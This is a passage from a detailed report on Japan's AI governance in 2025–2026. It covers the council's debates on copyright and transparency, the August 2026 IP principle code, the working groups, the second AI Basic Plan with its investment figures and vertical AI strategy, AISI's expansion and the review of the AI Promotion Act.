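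The adopted text contains no system for checking whether particular companies comply, though the government undertakes to monitor how people use AI and to revise the guidelines continuously. Procurement appears only as a way to give AI developers opportunities for development and trials, but the Digital Agency promised to consider the council's points on procurement when revising its own rules. The text does not mention Article 16, although a diagram in the November papers showed AISI's technical evaluations of models feeding into Article 16 research. On Naganuma's point, a footnote says that companies which disclose their efforts can expect a better reputation and a competitive advantage, which leaves any reward to the market.

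### Copyright

Japanese copyright law has an exception that covers much AI training, and the council disagreed about whether the state should do more for creators. Sadoshima said in November that he saw many apparent infringements in the content industry. He believed American AI companies were shaping the rules through lawsuits, while Japanese publishers and video and game companies had only raised the issue. He thought private companies could not catch up in time and wanted the state to decide how to deal with American and Chinese AI content. Onoda agreed in her closing remarks that companies could not handle the matter alone.

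Atsushi Okada wanted to keep the current copyright law and focus on transparency. In December he asked that the Basic Plan give transparency and payment equal weight, rather than lean too far towards payment. Yosuke Okada, who runs an AI company, warned against rules that would burden only Japanese firms. Ikegai thought both the Copyright Act and the AI Promotion Act had a role, and wanted the government to incorporate the results of its intellectual property work into the guidelines quickly.

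Rights holders outside the council asked for more than payment. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association has repeatedly told AI companies to get permission before using news. In November, it called for new legislation and warned that people who read AI summaries no longer visit the original sites, which cuts the income that pays for reporting. In December, it welcomed the passage on unfair data collection but asked for the "technically feasible" limit on transparency to be removed. The limit stayed. Individual creators asked for the right to refuse AI training, and one wrote that refusal and disclosure mattered more than a share of the profits. Another commenter argued that licensing each of the billions of sources behind a large model would be impossible for newcomers and would favour rich companies. The Cabinet Office answered that it did not intend to make licences compulsory.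 The adopted text does not give rights holders the right to refuse use of their work or to be paid for it.

The Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat told the council in November that its approach combined law, technology and contracts, and that its study group would examine disclosure by AI companies. In December it agreed with starting from soft law and winning public understanding. The education ministry added that the Agency for Cultural Affairs had already published its interpretation of copyright law and that creators and AI companies had a forum for talks.

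The secretariat's work led to a separate code in August 2026. 内閣府 modelled an early draft partly on the European Union's AI Act and on the "comply or explain" method of Japan's stewardship code for investors, under which an organisation follows a principle or explains why it does not. After public comment, officials reconsidered the reference to the EU law, partly because the Japanese code was only soft law, as a secretariat official explained in 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). 内閣府's revised draft keeps "comply or explain", omits the EU law from its statement of purpose and covers only generative AI offered to the public. The software industry group BSA's *「生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（修文案）」に関する意見* (2026) welcomed the much narrower scope and the assurance that companies would not have to reveal trade secrets.

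The government published the final code on 25 August with examples of suitable disclosures, according to 国立国会図書館's *知的財産戦略本部、生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コードを公表* (2026). Companies that accept all or part of it notify the government and describe on their websites how they train their models, what types of data they use and how they collect it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). Companies can reject the code, but creators can at least look up the disclosures of those that accept it. The guidelines had left such disclosure to individual requests.

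## Working groups and the second AI Basic Plan, 2026

The first AI Basic Plan lasted less than seven months. When ministers approved it on 19 December 2025, Takaichi cited the speed of change in AI and told Onoda to expand the plan by the following summer with a roadmap for public and private investment. Her instruction, quoted in the Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper on the revision, named investment targets, institutional reform, training and data strategy, four areas on which the first plan had little detail.

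### The working groups

Matsuo proposed six working groups on 4 November 2025 to prepare for the period after the first plan. They began work in February and had met at least 18 times by the end of March, while the council had met three times since September. The April paper gives the groups' themes and dates.

| Working group | Theme | Meetings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial structure | Investment targets | 2 and 27 February, 23 March |
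| Social framework | Institutional reform | 18 February; 3, 17 and 23 March |
| Training and recruitment | AI specialists | 26 February; 6, 10 and 25 March |
| Support for human capabilities | Human capabilities in the age of AI | 26 February, 11 and 30 March |
| Promotion of the Basic Plan | Data strategy | 18 February, 9 and 30 March |
| Promotion of the Basic Plan | Strengthening AISI | 18 February, 5 and 30 March |

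These are only five groups, since one handled two themes. The sixth is unidentified because the Cabinet Office's minutes of the November meeting do not name any of the groups. The April paper does not list the groups' members and, unlike the council's minutes, gives opinions without names.

The industrial structure group also does the detailed work on AI for a separate government group on AI and semiconductors, part of Takaichi's growth strategy. According to a February paper from the education ministry, 文部科学省 (2026), four council members also sit on the government group: Matsuo, Ito, Yosuke Okada and Murakami. Its other members include the heads of Fujitsu and the chipmaker Rapidus. The paper lists Murakami as both an executive of the insurer Sompo Holdings and director of AISI.

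In its interim conclusions, the industrial structure group advised Japan to concentrate on vertical AI and physical AI. One opinion was that Japan could hardly win in foundation models against countries that were years ahead and had far larger budgets. Another was that the rapid progress of recent years would not continue, which is a risky assumption for a long-term investment plan. The group did not set an investment target. One suggestion was to estimate how much GDP would grow if every company used AI as well as the best ones do, and then how much investment that would take. The group left the figures to the growth strategy council.

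The social framework group thought officials could no longer expect to get rules right the first time. It preferred a "permanent beta version", in which the government tries something and keeps improving it. One participant wanted more caution where life, health or human rights are at risk. Under the group's proposal, the Headquarters would set a direction and ask ministries to check their own rules and report back. The Expert Council would advise the Headquarters.

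The training group divided AI specialists into five types and expected the most demand for people who understand both AI and a particular workplace. The group on human capabilities worried about "AI shallow thinking", in which people accept a plausible answer and feel they have thought enough. Its central idea was human agency, the ability to set one's own questions, judge and take responsibility. The fifth group, on data, admitted that earlier government strategies had not really succeeded, because employees see organising data as a burden. It suggested using generative AI on imperfect data first, hoping that the benefits would persuade people to finish organising it.

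Much of this went into the second plan. A new fourth principle, "challenge and learning", takes up the idea of trying things first, and the footnotes repeat the five types of specialist and the components of human agency almost word for word. The working groups' contributions are therefore easier to trace in the text than most of the remarks in council meetings. But the Secretariat wrote both the April paper and the drafts of the plan, so the overlap does not show whether the ideas came from the experts or from officials.

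### From the April meeting to the cabinet decision

The full council discussed the groups' conclusions on 9 April. The earlier dispute over numerical targets continued, now about investment. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Yosuke Okada wanted half of all companies in Japan, including small firms, to adopt AI, and expected this to raise real growth by 0.5 to 1.6%. Naganuma asked for caution with numbers and wanted the targets to cover companies that provide or use AI as well as those that develop it. Ema wanted the targets to favour companies that develop AI responsibly. Harayama asked the government not to forget "frugal AI", small systems that directly improve daily life.

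In June, the Secretariat presented a draft of the plan (内閣府) to the Headquarters. The public could comment from Friday 19 to Tuesday 23 June, which gave organisations three working days. The Japan Association of New Economy accepted that the government had no legal duty to consult on the plan, but again asked for a comment period of about a month.

The government received about 9,000 comments, compared with 603 on the outline of the first plan. Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had written many of them. According to 内閣府's minutes of 26 June, he warned that mass submissions by bots defeat the purpose of consultation and could amount to obstruction of business, and he asked for technical and other countermeasures. The minutes contain no evidence for his suspicion or estimate of how many comments came from bots. Organised campaigns can also produce large numbers of comments, so the total is weak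 evidence of public opinion whether or not bots were involved.

Even without bots, the timetable left little time to consider the comments. The council met three days after comments closed, and the Secretariat presented a draft it had already revised in response to them. Reading 9,000 comments at two minutes each would take 300 hours. Members described the comments differently. Yosuke Okada thought most of them concerned wording, gaps in background knowledge and practical points, while Ema emphasised worries about human rights and the environment. Onoda said the main subject was how to achieve trustworthy AI.

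As before, the council left the final text to Matsuo, and the plan changed afterwards. The Cabinet Office's July version for the Headquarters has several passages missing from its 26 June draft. The government now counts unauthorised use of people's voices among the risks of AI. It promises guidance on how existing law protects voices and will consider new legislation. It also plans an AI and digital reform team in the Cabinet Secretariat to coordinate ministries. The Cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July.

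### What is new in the second plan

The second AI Basic Plan focuses on AI agents, systems that plan a task, carry it out, check the result and correct it, whereas the first focused on getting people to use AI. The government expects agents to run whole processes in companies and public offices, and wants organisations to redesign their work around them, a change it calls "AI transformation" (AX). The plan also reports that 180,000 government employees are using AI through Gennai, compared with the 100,000 Takaichi had asked for in December.

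The case for AX rests largely on the shortage of workers. In a talk on 15 July, the Cabinet Office's AI policy office said that the working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about a fifth in 30 years. It cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equal to about 12 million workers. The estimate can also be read as a forecast of how many jobs are at risk. The plan acknowledges this risk and promises more research on employment and more retraining.

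Another new term is "AI sovereignty". Japan wants to be able to choose and run AI without depending too much on one country or company, and to make products that other countries need, such as chips, materials and data centre equipment. The government wants systems in administration, defence and critical infrastructure to keep working if a foreign supplier cuts off access, but it does not aim to build everything at home.

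The ruling Liberal Democratic Party used the same vocabulary in the spring. The overview of 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), dated April, makes an "AI-driven nation" a national goal and calls for AX throughout society. The English edition, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), has a section on the shift from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty". Since AX and AI sovereignty also appear in the industrial structure group's conclusions, it is hard to tell who introduced them. In June, Ikegai instead wanted the plan to take account of the term "sovereign AI" because it was becoming common abroad.

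A footnote gives the investment figures that Takaichi had asked for. The envisaged public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 is 23.1 trillion yen in vertical AI, 10.5 trillion in physical AI, especially robots, and 68 trillion in the chips for such systems. Semiconductors would receive about two thirds of the 101.6 trillion yen total. The footnote also says that growth in total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, is expected to rise by 0.2 percentage points.

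These are assumptions rather than a budget, and the footnote does not separate public from private money. They come from a joint meeting of two other government councils on 24 June, the day after public comments closed, so the public could not comment on them. Onoda mentioned the total for AI and semiconductors to the Expert Council two days later, but the members' draft did not contain the figures. Kawahara thought that even a budget of this size could only plant seeds, since a single company developing self-driving cars can spend trillions of yen in ten years. He wanted the government to check which earlier projects were growing before it chose new ones.

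### The strategy for vertical AI

On 26 June the council discussed a draft field-by-field strategy for vertical AI (バーティカルＡＩ領域別戦略) alongside the plan. The government expects vertical AI to come first and to turn the experience of skilled workers into data, which physical AI would then use to control machines. A table from the growth strategy, which 文部科学省 (2026) circulated in April, puts the domestic market for vertical AI at about 3 trillion yen in 2030. According to the table, relying on other countries would send data abroad and increase Japan's deficit in digital services.

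The strategy sorts fields by market value, public value and strategic value. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) summary lists manufacturing, shipbuilding, logistics and transport, telecommunications, finance and drug discovery under market value, where the aim is competitive products and exports. In shipbuilding, for example, AI would automate welding, painting and steel bending. The public-value fields include medicine and care, farming and fisheries, construction, education, public administration and energy. In these fields the government mainly wants to make up for labour shortages, for instance by having AI draft nursing records. The strategic fields include defence.

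Kitano and Yosuke Okada found the three classes helpful, but Okada still wanted to know who would be responsible for carrying out the strategy, because money alone would not settle that. Fukuoka asked the government to make clear that fields missing from the list still mattered. Mori pointed out that knowledge in Japanese workplaces is deep but isolated, which favours many small projects led by the people who do the work. Such projects fit poorly with a strategy that ministries write field by field.

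Ministers received the strategy on 10 July. It covered 19 fields, including police operations, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026). The Cabinet Office text was still titled "interim summary", so the government had adopted the overall plan before finishing the strategy the plan depends on.

### Access, rights and liability

In June, Ito gave a new reason for using many AI models, an idea the first plan had not taken up. Referring to discussions at the G7 summit, he said it would act as a deterrent, because a country or company has less reason to cut off Japan's access if Japan can switch to other models. He did not think Japan had to build all the models itself. Kitano also mentioned the danger of an AI embargo.

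The argument holds only if the alternatives are good enough. Ito partly addressed this by asking the government to test how well models perform and where Japan's own systems are weak, then advise companies on which models they need for which purposes. The second plan includes the use of several models to keep systems running. That wording was already in the draft before he spoke on 26 June, but it is much closer to his position than anything in the first plan.

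Ema thought the vertical AI strategy leaned towards the economy and innovation. In public services and care, she wanted fairness, human rights and justice to count alongside productivity. She also found too little in the plan about accountability and asked for arrangements that leave no gaps in responsibility. Ikegai thought references to gender-based violence and minorities were lacking, and considered these topics better established in Western debates. The July text includes promises to consider human rights and make responsibility clearer within organisations, but these were already in the June draft. The July governance section still has no mention of gender or minorities.

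Fukuoka and Naganuma were more concerned with who pays when an AI agent causes damage. Fukuoka said that uncertainty about liability was keeping Japanese companies from using agents, and that both the economy ministry's guide to civil liability and the AI Guidelines for Business had left the subject for later. Naganuma wanted to go beyond the general principle that humans should be involved, because companies need to know when a person must step in and who has final responsibility. At present each company decides this for itself.

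The second plan does not answer these questions. The first plan had put the economy ministry in charge of studying civil liability. The second gives the lead to the Cabinet Office and extends the study to AI agents, but commits the government only to "continue" studying the subject. A footnote describes three possible roles for people, from approving individual steps to supervising the whole process, without choosing one.

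Yamaguchi raised two problems with vertical AI. In policing and defence, people fear that the state will monitor them, so he thought public acceptance would depend on clear purposes and transparency. He also expected closer integration to increase the risk that one supplier takes the whole market and customers cannot leave. The second problem is central to the strategy because the government defines vertical AI as the integration of data, models and applications for one field. Yamaguchi wanted avoiding lock-in to be a principle in every field, not only in public administration. The plan warns against excessive dependence on particular countries or companies, but it mainly addresses Japan's position as a country, and a hospital could also be locked in to a Japanese supplier.

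### How far to enlarge AISI

Support for a larger AISI was already broad in November 2025. That month, Onoda told the council that she and Murakami had attended Takaichi's meeting with Anthropic, an American AI company that had signed a cooperation agreement with AISI. Murakami said her institute had fewer people than its British counterpart. The first plan then promised to roughly double its staff immediately.

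In 2026, the working group gave AISI four tasks: developing ways to measure AI safety, evaluating models itself, collecting information on risks and incidents, and leading international cooperation. The group proposed that AISI evaluate new models from companies with which it has agreements, so it would have access only where a company agrees to cooperate. AISI would later test agents and physical AI. It would also provide technical support for investigations under Article 16 and share information on AI incidents with security bodies and the defence ministry.

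Some participants doubted that AISI had the resources for all this, and they disagreed about whether it should also calm public fears about AI. One noted that companies which train specialists lose them to better-paying firms, and called for a proper career path. In April, Murakami described AISI's role as "line 1.5", referring to a risk management model in which the first line does the work, the second oversees risks and the third checks independently. AISI would work with companies and ministries while they decide what is acceptable, instead of only checking against fixed rules afterwards. That could make its advice more practical but would make it harder for AISI to judge the results independently.

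The second plan gives AISI most of these tasks, including evaluation of advanced models that could threaten national security. It also promises a system for using test results to inform rules and guidelines. It promises more technical staff but drops the first plan's doubling and its comparison with Britain. The April paper had also raised the possibility of stable funding and of making the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for AISI, but the plan's section on governance settles neither. In June, Ema and Matsuo also called for more staff in the Secretariat's AI policy office.

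### Reviewing the AI Promotion Act

The Act provides for a review and, if necessary, changes, according to a summary by the Cabinet Office (内閣府). In April, Ikegai wanted the Act to be improved continuously because technology was moving so fast. Atsushi Okada agreed that the government should keep examining it, but put more emphasis on using existing powers. He proposed quick investigations of malicious infringements, along with help for rights holders willing to license their work.

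Under the second plan, the government will both use Article 16 more flexibly and "actively and continuously" review AI rules, including the Act. The plan does not list provisions to change or set a date for a bill. Outside the council, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Council argued on 29 June that modernising rules for AI should include adding or tightening rules where the risks require it. In August, the law firm One Asia Lawyers told its clients to treat the present law as an intermediate stage.

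On 26 June, Ikegai welcomed the commitment and asked for a place where specialists, including academics, could work on it intensively. At the end of the meeting, Matsuo announced a new working group on AI institutions, citing the growing risks from AI and cyberattacks. He also asked the existing group on promoting the Basic Plan to spend the summer on ways to track AX, and invited other council members to join. The June minutes list no members or deadline for the new group. It is unclear whether the new group had met by December 2026 or whether the government had begun drafting an amendment by then.
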